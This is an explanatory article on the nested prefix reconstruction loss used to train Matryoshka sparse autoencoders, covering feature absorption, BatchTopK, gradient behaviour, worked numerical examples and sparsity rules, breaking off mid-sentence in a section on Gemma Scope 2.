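# The nested prefix reconstruction loss of Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

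## Sparse autoencoders and the problem that nested training addresses

The nested prefix reconstruction loss is the training objective of the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a neural network's internal activity. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs that activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses several prefixes, or initial stretches, of one dictionary, each containing the shorter ones. Each prefix must reconstruct the activity on its own, and the loss adds up their errors. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey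 of that field, traces sparse autoencoders back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has an activation vector for every token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number in the vector usually responds to many unrelated things rather than to one concept. A common hypothesis is that the model stores concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors and lets those directions overlap slightly, so that it can store far more concepts than there are numbers in the vector.

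*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) distinguishes features from latents, two terms that earlier work had used interchangeably. A feature is a concept that the model represents in its activations. A latent is one entry in the autoencoder's hidden layer, and it may or may not match a feature. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, and researchers know the features exactly only in synthetic data that they built from features they chose.

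Write $x$ for an activation vector. The autoencoder has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies the function $\sigma$, which sets negative results to zero and, in most designs, many small positive ones too. This gives one activation $f_i(x)$ for each latent $i$, and a latent is active on an input when its activation is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction $d_i$. The decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by summing the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, and adding a bias $b_{dec}$ that is the same for every input. The dictionary is the full set of latents with their decoder directions. It normally has many more latents than $x$ has entries. For example, one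 model discussed below has activation vectors of 768 numbers, and the largest dictionaries for it have about 25,000 latents.

Training lowers the squared reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. A dictionary with more latents than $x$ has numbers could do this by copying $x$, so training also has to keep the number of active latents small. This number is usually reported as L0, the average number of latents active per input. Reconstruction quality is usually reported as variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the autoencoder's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation vector. For example, a standard autoencoder that Bussmann, Nabeshima and their co-authors tested on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, explained 72% of the variance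 with an L0 of 40.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Early sparse autoencoders kept the number of active latents small with a penalty proportional to the sum of all activations, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large, and reaching a given L0 requires trying different penalty strengths. Makhzani and Frey had proposed a more direct rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied this TopK rule to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The rule removes the need for an L1 penalty, so the loss is the squared error plus a small auxiliary term, and L0 equals K by construction. In their tests, TopK also gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than the L1 penalty, and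 the advantage grew with dictionary size.

The auxiliary term addresses dead latents, which stop activating during training and then receive no further gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no measures to prevent it. Their auxiliary term trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the other latents, so the dead ones receive a gradient again.

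TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole training batch instead. For a batch of $B$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $B \times K$ largest activations, so the average per input is still K but the individual count can vary. With the paper's batch size of 4,096 and a K of 32, it keeps 131,072 activations. In one of the trained dictionaries, the count ranged from a single latent on some inputs to more than 80 on others. The inputs that used few latents included the beginning-of-sequence token, which carries almost no information. Because this rule makes each input's result depend on the other inputs in the batch, the paper replaces it after training with a single fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over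 many batches.

### Broad latents break as the dictionary grows

Adding latents to a dictionary improves the metrics that training optimises. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents, and that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Their largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents. They also pointed out that an infinitely wide dictionary with K = 1 could give every possible activation vector its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly but explain nothing about them.

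Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but a milder form of the problem appears at ordinary sizes. The Matryoshka paper studies it in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It trains standard autoencoders with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents on this model, then traces what happens to individual latents from one size to the next. To link a latent in a small dictionary with its likely descendants in a larger one, the paper compares the activations of both on only the tokens where the candidate descendant is active.

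In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent is active on words for girls and women, including "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The 1,000-latent dictionary has a nearly identical latent that is active on most of the same words but not on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents. The decoder direction of the "Lily" latent combines a component for the name with a component for "female", so someone who reads only the list of active latents would not see that the model treats "Lily" as a female name.

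This example is hand-picked. According to the paper's appendix, its diagrams show sets of latents chosen because they were likely to show the effect, not the whole model. "Female word" and "Lily" are parent and child features, because "Lily" never occurs without "female word" while "female word" often occurs without "Lily". The "female words" latent shows absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Splitting is the wider phenomenon in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found a harmless instance, a dictionary with one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a small l. Both are easy to identify, and for some purposes two latents may be more useful than one. Splitting does damage when no latent remains for the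 general concept, for example when separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a "punctuation" latent.

Absorption is the worse of the two problems because it is hard to notice. A latent that fails to fire on a few of the inputs it should detect still looks like a good detector in any sample of its strongest activations. Anyone who relied on it to flag deceptive behaviour, for example, would miss some cases, and no description of the latent would predict which ones.

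### Why the usual loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues give a short proof that absorption lowers the loss. Take a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An input contains neither of them, or $p$ alone, or $p + c$. In the clean solution one latent detects and writes $p$, another detects and writes $c$, and on $p + c$ both have activation 1. Now pick a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Let the parent latent's encoder look for $p - \delta c$ instead of $p$, and let the child latent's decoder write $c + \delta p$ instead of $c$. On $p$ alone nothing changes. On $p + c$ the parent latent's activation falls to $1 - \delta$, the child latent's stays at 1, and the reconstruction is

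$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

So the error is zero for every value of $\delta$, while the sum of the activations on such an input drops from 2 to $2 - \delta$. Increasing $\delta$ therefore lowers the L1 penalty without raising the reconstruction error. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent, the average sum of activations is 0.30 in the clean solution and 0.25 with full absorption. At $\delta = 1$ the parent latent does not fire on the child's inputs, so average L0 falls by the same amount.

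The proof covers only this one family of weights, and it shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it. To test that, Chanin and colleagues ran a small simulation with the frequencies just given, using four features in a 50-dimensional space and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one became the child of another, the parent latent stopped firing when the child was present, exactly as predicted, and the two unrelated features were still recovered. Partial absorption also occurred when the hierarchy was not strict. With a child that appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but at about two thirds of its normal strength.

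The same pattern appeared in a real model. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. One of its dictionaries has a latent that detects tokens beginning with S fairly well, but it is inactive on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" is active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent points only slightly towards "starts with S", with about a fifth of the S latent's alignment. But on this token it is about five times as active as the S latent normally is, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect almost disappeared when the experimenters removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before switching it off, which is good evidence that the "short" latent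 was also representing the general feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they examined, with more of it in the wider and sparser ones. They concluded that adjusting the size or the sparsity would not eliminate it. A large dictionary captures detail that a small one misses, but it damages the broad latents that the small one keeps. Practitioners had been using a series of dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer, which takes a lot of compute and leaves open which one to consult for a given concept.

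### Training general latents without the specific ones

Absorption does no harm to the reconstruction only because the "Lily" latent is always there to supply the missing "female" component. Matryoshka training changes this by putting the latents in a fixed order and computing several reconstructions of each input, each from a prefix, meaning only the first $m$ latents. If a prefix contains the "female words" latent but not the "Lily" latent, and the "female words" latent doesn't fire on the word "Lily", the whole "female" component goes into the error. Training can reduce that error by making the "female words" latent fire on the word "Lily" as well. The main dictionary in the Matryoshka paper has 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and training sums the squared errors of all five reconstructions. If the "female words" latent is among the first 2,048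 and the "Lily" latent is not, up to four of the five reconstructions exclude the "Lily" latent, depending on its position. Broad latents should end up early, since a latent that is useful on many inputs removes more error from a short prefix than a rare one does. The objective contains no term for generality, however, so this expectation needs checking against trained dictionaries. The reconstruction from the full dictionary still gains from absorption, and short prefixes introduce another distortion called hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that its prefix has too few latents to represent separately.

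Both ideas predate sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) trained autoencoders while dropping every hidden unit after a randomly chosen index. They proved that, for a nearly linear autoencoder with orthonormal decoder directions, this recovers the principal components in order of importance. In *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) summed the training loss over nested prefixes of a single embedding vector, at a few chosen lengths, so that users could shorten the vector to suit the computing power they had.

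Two groups independently applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in December 2024 and posted their results about a week apart under the same name. Noa Nabeshima worked on the TinyStories model and drew new prefix lengths at random for every training batch. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda worked on Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK and five fixed prefix lengths. Bussmann and Nabeshima then wrote a joint paper with Adam Karvonen and Nanda, published at ICML in 2025. It uses random prefix lengths for its synthetic data and fixed ones for its main experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

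## The loss and how it is computed

### Summing the error over prefixes

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder has the same parameters as an ordinary one: the encoder weights $W_{enc}$ and offset $b_{enc}$, one decoder direction for each latent, and the bias $b_{dec}$. Only the training objective differs. The encoder runs once on each input and gives an activation for every latent.

The designer chooses $n$ prefix lengths, $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the size of the whole dictionary. Level $i$ reconstructs the input from the first $m_i$ latents:

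$$\hat{x}_i = b_{dec} + \sum_{k=1}^{m_i} f_k(x)\, d_k$$

In this formula, $k$ counts latents and $i$ counts levels. Every level uses the same activations $f_k(x)$ and adds the same bias. A shorter prefix leaves out the later terms of the sum without rescaling the rest. The last level uses all the latents, so $\hat{x}_n$ is the reconstruction that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would give with these weights.

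The loss that Bussmann and colleagues use adds up the squared errors of all the levels:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Training averages this loss over a batch of inputs. Here $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an auxiliary loss and the constant $\alpha$ sets its strength. The formula itself does not limit the number of active latents. In the main experiments, BatchTopK, which is part of $\sigma$, sets that limit. The next section covers how such a rule interacts with the levels.

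A more general form gives each level a weight $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the original Matryoshka loss. Setting $w_n = 1$ and all the other weights to 0 gives the ordinary BatchTopK loss, so a standard BatchTopK autoencoder is a Matryoshka autoencoder with a single level. Weights in between give compromises between the two, and a later section compares some of them on language models. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes only the balance between the reconstruction errors and the auxiliary term.

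The auxiliary term is the one that Gao and colleagues introduced to revive dead latents. Write $e = x - \hat{x}_n$ for the error that the full dictionary leaves on an input, and $\hat{e}$ for a reconstruction of that error from dead latents only. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

The standard auxiliary loss uses the error of the full dictionary and ignores a latent's position. A dead latent near the start of the dictionary is therefore first trained to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses, which may be a very specific detail. Once it is active again, the reconstruction error of every prefix that contains it also trains it. Some experiments on synthetic data instead compute a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix.

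### One encoder pass and a running reconstruction

Computing each level from scratch would waste work, since each prefix contains all the shorter ones. The code that Bussmann and colleagues publish in their appendix avoids this by building up a single reconstruction in stages:

1. Subtract the bias from the inputs, multiply by the encoder weights, set negative results to zero, and apply BatchTopK once to the whole dictionary.
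2. Start the reconstruction at the bias alone.
3. Take the first block of latents, multiply their activations by their decoder directions, and add the result to the reconstruction. Record the error.
4. Do the same for each later block, adding it to what is already there and recording the error each time.
5. Add up the recorded errors.

After the last block, the running reconstruction is the output of the full dictionary. In the main experiments the five blocks contain 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 34,816 latents.

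The listing differs from the formula in three details. It has no separate encoder offset, but subtracting $b_{dec}$ from the input before encoding has the same effect as an offset of $-W_{enc}b_{dec}$. It averages the squared differences over all the numbers in the batch, while the formula sums them for each input. This divides every level's error by the same constant, so the levels keep their relative importance. It also leaves out the auxiliary term, and anyone who adds it has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the scale of the mean.

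Reconstructing the five prefixes separately would mean multiplying activations by 118,784 decoder directions for each input, because each larger prefix repeats the blocks in the smaller ones. The running reconstruction uses each of the 65,536 directions once, as an ordinary autoencoder does. Training with five levels still took about 50% longer than standard training, and the increase depends on the number of levels. The matrix products are no larger than in an ordinary autoencoder, so the extra time probably comes from handling five partial reconstructions and their gradients separately.

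Noa Nabeshima's implementation with random prefixes takes a similar amount of compute. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, an undated draft of Nabeshima's original post, notes that a naive version would need ten forward passes per batch, one for each prefix. Reusing computation between the prefixes reduces training time to 1.5 times that of a standard autoencoder.

### A worked example

Take a dictionary of three latents whose decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, with a bias of zero. Suppose the latents have activations 3, 2 and 1 on some input, and that together they reconstruct it exactly:

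$$x = 3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$$

Suppose the prefixes have lengths 1, 2 and 3. The first prefix reconstructs $3d_1$ and misses $2d_2 + d_3$. Because the directions are at right angles, its squared error is the sum of the squares of the missing activations, $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. The second prefix misses only $d_3$, and the third misses nothing. Now suppose the same three latents are stored in the opposite order, with activations 1, 2 and 3.

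| Prefix | Error with order 3, 2, 1 | Error with order 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| First two latents | 1 | 9 |
| All three latents | 0 | 0 |
| Summed loss | 6 | 22 |

The ordinary loss uses only the last row of errors, so it is 0 for both orders and does not distinguish them. The summed loss is almost four times as large for the second order. In this example, each latent adds its squared activation once for every prefix that leaves it out. In the better order, the latent with activation 3 is never left out, the one with activation 2 is left out once, and the one with activation 1 is left out twice, so the summed loss is $0 + 4 + 2 = 6$.

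The order of the latents affects the loss only through which block each latent is in. If the prefixes had lengths 2 and 3, the orders 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 1 would both give a loss of 1, because both put the same two latents in the first block. In general, swapping two latents within a block leaves every level's reconstruction unchanged, so the loss is also unchanged. A dictionary of 65,536 latents with five prefixes is therefore ordered only into five blocks, and any order within a block has to come from something else.

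Training also differs from the comparison in that gradient descent gradually changes each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction instead of rearranging finished latents. An order emerges because latents at different positions receive different gradients. Some versions of the method also re-sort the latents during training, which a later section covers.

### The gradient depends on the block

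Write $r_i = x - \hat{x}_i$ for the residual of level $i$, the part of the input that its prefix fails to reconstruct. Consider latent $k$ in block $j$. Its decoder direction $d_k$ appears in the reconstruction of level $j$ and of every later level, and in no earlier one. In each level where it appears, a small change in $d_k$ changes the reconstruction by $f_k(x)$ times as much, so that level's squared error has the gradient $-2 f_k(x)\, r_i$. Adding up the levels with their weights gives

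$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_k} = -2 f_k(x) \sum_{i=j}^{n} w_i\, r_i$$

leaving aside the auxiliary term. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step moves $d_k$ towards the weighted sum of the residuals from its own level onwards, in proportion to how active the latent is. In an ordinary autoencoder the sum has only one term, the residual of the full dictionary. With five equally weighted levels, a latent in the first block has five terms and a latent in the last block has one. The early terms are usually also the largest, since a short prefix leaves more of the input unexplained. The bias belongs to every level, so it behaves like a latent in the first block that is always active.

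In the three-latent example, the residuals for the order 3, 2, 1 are $2d_2 + d_3$, then $d_3$, then zero. With equal weights, the sum for the first latent is $2d_2 + 2d_3$, so a training step on this input adds some of $d_2$ and $d_3$ to the first latent's direction, even though the full dictionary already reconstructs the input perfectly. The second latent's direction moves towards $d_3$, and the third's doesn't change. Inputs on which the first latent is active without the other two push its direction back, so it settles at a compromise that depends on how often the features occur together. This compromise is hedging, and it is caused by the same terms that put the latents in order.

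The encoder receives a similar gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation $f_k(x)$ is $-2\sum_{i \ge j} w_i\, r_i \cdot d_k$, so training raises the activation when the weighted sum of residuals has a positive component along $d_k$. This gradient reaches the latent's encoder weights only on inputs where the activation is nonzero.

Bussmann and colleagues also tried removing the later gradient terms. In their stop-gradient variant, each partial reconstruction is held fixed for the levels that build on it, so the gradient for a latent in block $j$ uses only the residual of level $j$. Short prefixes then train as if the rest of the dictionary did not exist. This variant had less absorption at low L0 but did worse on several other measures, including how well the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions. They kept the full gradient.

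### What absorption costs under the summed loss

The loss does not always penalise absorption. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, $p$ is the parent direction and $c$ is the child direction. On an input $p + c$, the parent latent contributes $(1-\delta)p$ and the child latent contributes $c + \delta p$, so the full reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. Whether the summed loss penalises this absorption depends on the positions of the two latents in the dictionary.

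- If the parent latent comes earlier and a prefix ends between the two, that prefix reconstructs only $(1-\delta)p$. Its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$, compared with 1 without absorption. Absorption adds $\delta^2$ for every prefix that ends between them.
- If the two latents are in the same block, every prefix contains both or neither. The errors are 0 or 2 whatever the value of $\delta$, and absorption is still free.
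- If the child latent comes earlier and a prefix ends between them, that prefix reconstructs $c + \delta p$ and its error is $(1-\delta)^2$. This falls from 1 to 0 as $\delta$ increases, so the loss now favours complete absorption.

Inputs that contain $p$ alone do not change this, since $\delta$ has no effect on them. The summed loss therefore works against absorption only when the general latent is in an earlier block than the specific one. Even then, it mainly stops a gap from opening. While $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, the general latent is still active on $p + c$, and the short prefix's error pushes its activation back up. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is off on that input, so the input no longer contributes a gradient to the latent's encoder.

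The calculation keeps the parent latent's decoder direction fixed at $p$. With hedging, that direction would also contain some of $c$, which would change the numbers.

### Fixed prefixes

The designer can fix the prefix lengths before training. For their main dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues gave the first four blocks 1/32, 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4 of the latents and the fifth block the rest. Each of the 2,048 latents in the first block appears in five error terms, each latent in the second block appears in four, and so on down to one for the fifth block. The 53% of latents in the fifth block therefore train only on the error of the full reconstruction.

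Other choices put the first boundaries much earlier. The dictionaries in the LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* have 32,768 latents and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, each four times as long as the one before. The last block therefore contains three quarters of the latents. The two shortest prefixes have far fewer latents than the language model's activation vector has dimensions, and the post explains that they make it easier to study which features the autoencoder learns first.

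With fixed prefixes, the boundaries stay in the same place throughout training. Latents 1 through 2,048 of the main dictionary all receive gradients from the same number of error terms, and latent 2,049 receives gradients from one fewer. In every batch, a prefix ends between a parent at position 2,000 and a child at position 2,100, but never between a parent at position 100 and a child at position 2,000.

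### Random prefixes

Nabeshima's method uses ten prefixes for every batch, and all the inputs in the batch share them. One is always the full dictionary, and the other nine come from a truncated Pareto distribution, which makes short prefixes common and long ones rare. The exponent controls how fast the probability falls. If draws start at 1 and cannot exceed the dictionary size $N$, the probability that a prefix with exponent 0.5 reaches position $k$ is

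$$P(k) = \frac{k^{-0.5} - N^{-0.5}}{1 - N^{-0.5}}$$

A latent at position $k$ therefore appears in $1 + 9P(k)$ error terms per batch on average, where the 1 stands for the full dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues report the exponent of 0.5 for a small synthetic experiment with 20 latents. The language model dictionaries in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* had about 25,000 latents. With $N = 25{,}000$, the same exponent gives the averages below, shown next to the counts for the fixed prefixes of the 65,536-latent dictionary.

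| Position of the latent | Random prefixes, 25,000 latents | Fixed prefixes, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 1.01 | 2 |

These averages assume that the nine draws are independent, in which case about half of the sampled prefixes contain four latents or fewer. Almost all the extra training pressure therefore falls on a small group of latents at the start of the dictionary. Drawing without repeats would produce more long prefixes and raise the values in the middle of the table.

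Nabeshima includes the full dictionary as a prefix in every batch because the later latents would otherwise train on too few examples. By the formula, if all ten prefixes came from the Pareto distribution, the latent at position 10,000 would appear in a prefix about once every 27 batches, and the one at position 20,000 about once every 133. In the other batches, they would receive no reconstruction gradient.

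Random prefixes have no permanent blocks, since any position can be a boundary in some batch. Their effect on two given latents depends on how often a sampled prefix ends between them. With a parent at position 100 and a child at position 1,000, about 0.6 prefixes per batch do so on average. If the child is at position 101 instead, a prefix separates them only about once in 220 batches. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* lists this rare separation of nearby latents as an open problem. Nabeshima suspects that it allows absorption when the child occurs about as often as the parent without the child, and doubts that using more prefixes per batch would fix it.

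### Sampling one prefix per step

Not every description of the method adds up several errors in each step. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define the Matryoshka objective with a single prefix length $m$, which each training step draws with probability $p(m)$. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{m} p(m)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{(m)} \rVert^2$$

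where $\hat{x}_{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Elsewhere the same paper refers to several dictionary sizes per batch, and the code that Bussmann and colleagues published computes all five errors every time.

The two versions agree in expectation, up to a constant factor, when the probabilities are proportional to the level weights. With five equally weighted levels, each prefix has a probability of 1/5, and the expected loss is one fifth of the sum. In the three-latent example, the error at each step would be 5, 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 2, a third of 6. The same reasoning applies to Nabeshima's version, whose expected loss is a sum over every possible prefix length, each weighted by nine times its Pareto probability, with an extra 1 for the full dictionary. Sampling a single prefix per step would match it, up to a constant factor, by using the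 full dictionary with probability 1/10 and otherwise drawing the length from the Pareto distribution.

Dividing the reconstruction loss by a constant does not change which dictionary minimises it, but it does change the balance with any other term in the loss. When a single sampled level replaces a sum over five levels, $\alpha$ must also be divided by five to keep the same balance. The two versions also train differently even when their expected losses match. If each step samples one of five prefixes with equal probability, the latents in the last block receive a reconstruction gradient in only one step out of five on average. Bussmann and colleagues trained with Adam, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so an occasional large gradient and a steady small one with the same average produce different updates.

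## Combining the loss with a sparsity rule

The sparsity rule used with the summed reconstruction errors determines how latents at different positions share the limited number of activations. It also determines whether a user can later cut the trained dictionary down to one of its prefixes.

### A penalty in every level

Nabeshima's method adds a sparsity penalty to each level's error, so every prefix has the complete loss of a small sparse autoencoder:

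$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{m_i} s(f_k(x)) \Big)$$

The function $s$ grows with the activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The toy model of Bussmann and colleagues uses the L1 penalty, $s(f) = f$. Nabeshima's TinyStories dictionaries and their ordinary baseline dictionaries use a logarithmic penalty. This discourages weak activations but shrinks strong ones much less than L1 does, because its slope falls as the activation grows. With $s(f) = \log(1+f)$, for example, the slope is 1 at an activation of 0 and 0.1 at an activation of 9.

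When the sparsity penalty is applied at every level, a latent in the first of five blocks appears in five error terms and five penalty terms, so the balance between error and penalty is the same as for a latent in the last block. A single penalty on the whole dictionary would change that balance. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and the input contains $a$ times that direction. If the latent appears in $q$ levels and has activation $f$, a penalty at every level gives a loss of $q\big((a-f)^2 + \lambda f\big)$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ for any $q$. A single penalty gives a loss of $q(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/(2q)$. With a single penalty and $\lambda = 1$, a latent in the last block would be active only when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but a latent in the first block would be active when $a$ exceeds 0.1.

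The L1 version still leaves some absorption in place. Return to the parent direction $p$ and child direction $c$ from the proof by Chanin and colleagues, with the parent latent in an earlier block. Suppose that $u$ levels contain only the parent latent and $v$ levels contain both. On the input $p + c$, absorption of strength $\delta$ raises the summed error by $u\delta^2$ and lowers the summed penalty by $(u+v)\lambda\delta$. The best value is

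$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{\lambda v}{2u}$$

as long as this is below 1. The first term is the shrinkage that L1 causes in any latent, and the second is absorption. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and five levels, the absorption term is 0.0125 if four levels separate the two latents and 0.2 if only one does. This calculation ignores the slight lengthening of the child latent's decoder direction, but it shows that the nested errors limit absorption under an L1 penalty without removing it.

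A penalty coefficient affects L0 only indirectly, so Nabeshima used a controller that raises the coefficient during training when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are. The target L0 was 15, 30 or 60 for the TinyStories dictionaries and about 1.23 for the toy model of Bussmann and colleagues. The controller regulates only the average number of active latents, so how many come from each block is learned in training. Nabeshima listed as open questions how much to regularise different latents and how to combine nested prefixes with TopK.

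### One BatchTopK budget for all levels

Bussmann and colleagues applied BatchTopK once, to the whole dictionary, before computing any of the partial reconstructions. Early and late latents therefore compete for the same $B \times K$ places. No prefix has its own limit on active latents, and training determines how many are active in each.

Consider a dictionary of four latents, with latents 1 and 2 in the first block and latents 3 and 4 in the second. A batch contains two inputs, A and B, and K is 2, so BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations. Before selection, the activations are these:

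| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so latent 2 is active on input A. Suppose latent 4 learns to respond to input B with an activation of 2.5. The four largest activations are now 5, 4, 3 and 2.5, so latent 2 is no longer active on input A, even though neither input A nor the first block has changed. If the decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors and input A contains 2 units of latent 2's direction, the first level's squared error on A rises by 4.

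This extra error produces no gradient for latent 4, because latent 4 isn't part of the first level and the selection step has no gradient. Latent 4 trains only on the error of the full dictionary, and its activation on input B may well have reduced that error by more than 4. BatchTopK ranks activations by size and ignores a latent's position in the dictionary, so early latents gain an advantage only through the larger gradients that reach their encoders, which tend to push their activations up.

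A separate budget for each level would prevent later latents from displacing earlier ones, but a latent could then be active at one level and inactive at the next. With a budget of two latents per input, the first level would reconstruct input A from latents 1 and 2, while the full dictionary would use latents 1 and 3. The running reconstruction could not simply add the next block, because it would also have to subtract latent 2's contribution.

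BatchTopK also changes the incentive for absorption. The L1 penalty falls with any decrease in the parent latent's activation, but BatchTopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not directly reward smaller activations. Absorption frees a slot only when the parent latent's activation on $p + c$ drops below the batch's cut-off. The slot then goes to the latent with the next-highest activation in the batch, possibly on a different input.

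### Why a fixed threshold allows cutting

After training, a fixed threshold $\theta$ replaces BatchTopK, so this competition ends. A latent is active whenever its own activation reaches $\theta$, regardless of the other latents and inputs. For any prefix length $m$, encoding with the full dictionary and keeping the first $m$ activations therefore gives the same result as encoding with only the first $m$ latents.

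In the example, a threshold of 2.2 would keep the activations 5 and 4 on input A, and 3 and 2.5 on input B. Deleting latents 3 and 4 would then leave latent 1 active on both inputs, as before. If BatchTopK with K = 2 were still used after the deletion, the two remaining latents would have four activations for four places. BatchTopK would keep all of them, including the weak ones it had rejected when the dictionary was full. The shortened dictionary would then have far more active latents than its prefix had during training.

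The threshold also saves computation. A user who needs only the first 2,048 of the 65,536 latents in the main dictionary can compute just their encoder rows, 1/32 of the total. The threshold does not exactly match training, where each batch had its own cut-off and an activation near $\theta$ might have been kept or dropped depending on the batch.

Plain TopK also lets later latents displace earlier ones, but only on the same input. With K = 2, latent 2 does not fire on input A because latents 1 and 3 have larger activations there. When latent 4 starts to respond to input B, it displaces latent 2 on input B and changes nothing on input A. However, TopK usually stays in place after training, so this competition continues at inference. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that under such a rule every newly active latent forces another one to switch off.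 To get the reconstruction that a prefix gave during training, a user would have to compute activations for the full dictionary, apply TopK and only then discard the later latents, which saves no encoder computation.

The conversion to a threshold can make labels confusing. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing trained dictionaries, hosts one of the BatchTopK dictionaries released with *a bunch of matryoshka saes*. The site's *20-RES-MATRYOSHKA-DC* page lists the architecture as "jumprelu", even though the source file's name includes "batch-topk". The JumpReLU activation function sets everything below a threshold to zero, so the label correctly describes the dictionary at inference but not how it was trained.

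### JumpReLU and Gemma Scope 2

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent learns its own threshold during training:

$$f_k(x) = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if } z_k > \theta_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z_k$ is the latent's activation before the threshold. The same rule applies in training and at inference, so a user can cut the dictionary to a prefix without converting anything. The sparsity pressure comes from a penalty on the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so its ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training uses an approximate gradient instead, known as a straight-through estimator.

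The largest public release of this kind is for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a blog post of 19 December, introduced an open collection of interpretability tools for the whole model family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team trained the dictionaries with "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption. The technical report by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, gives the sparsity term as

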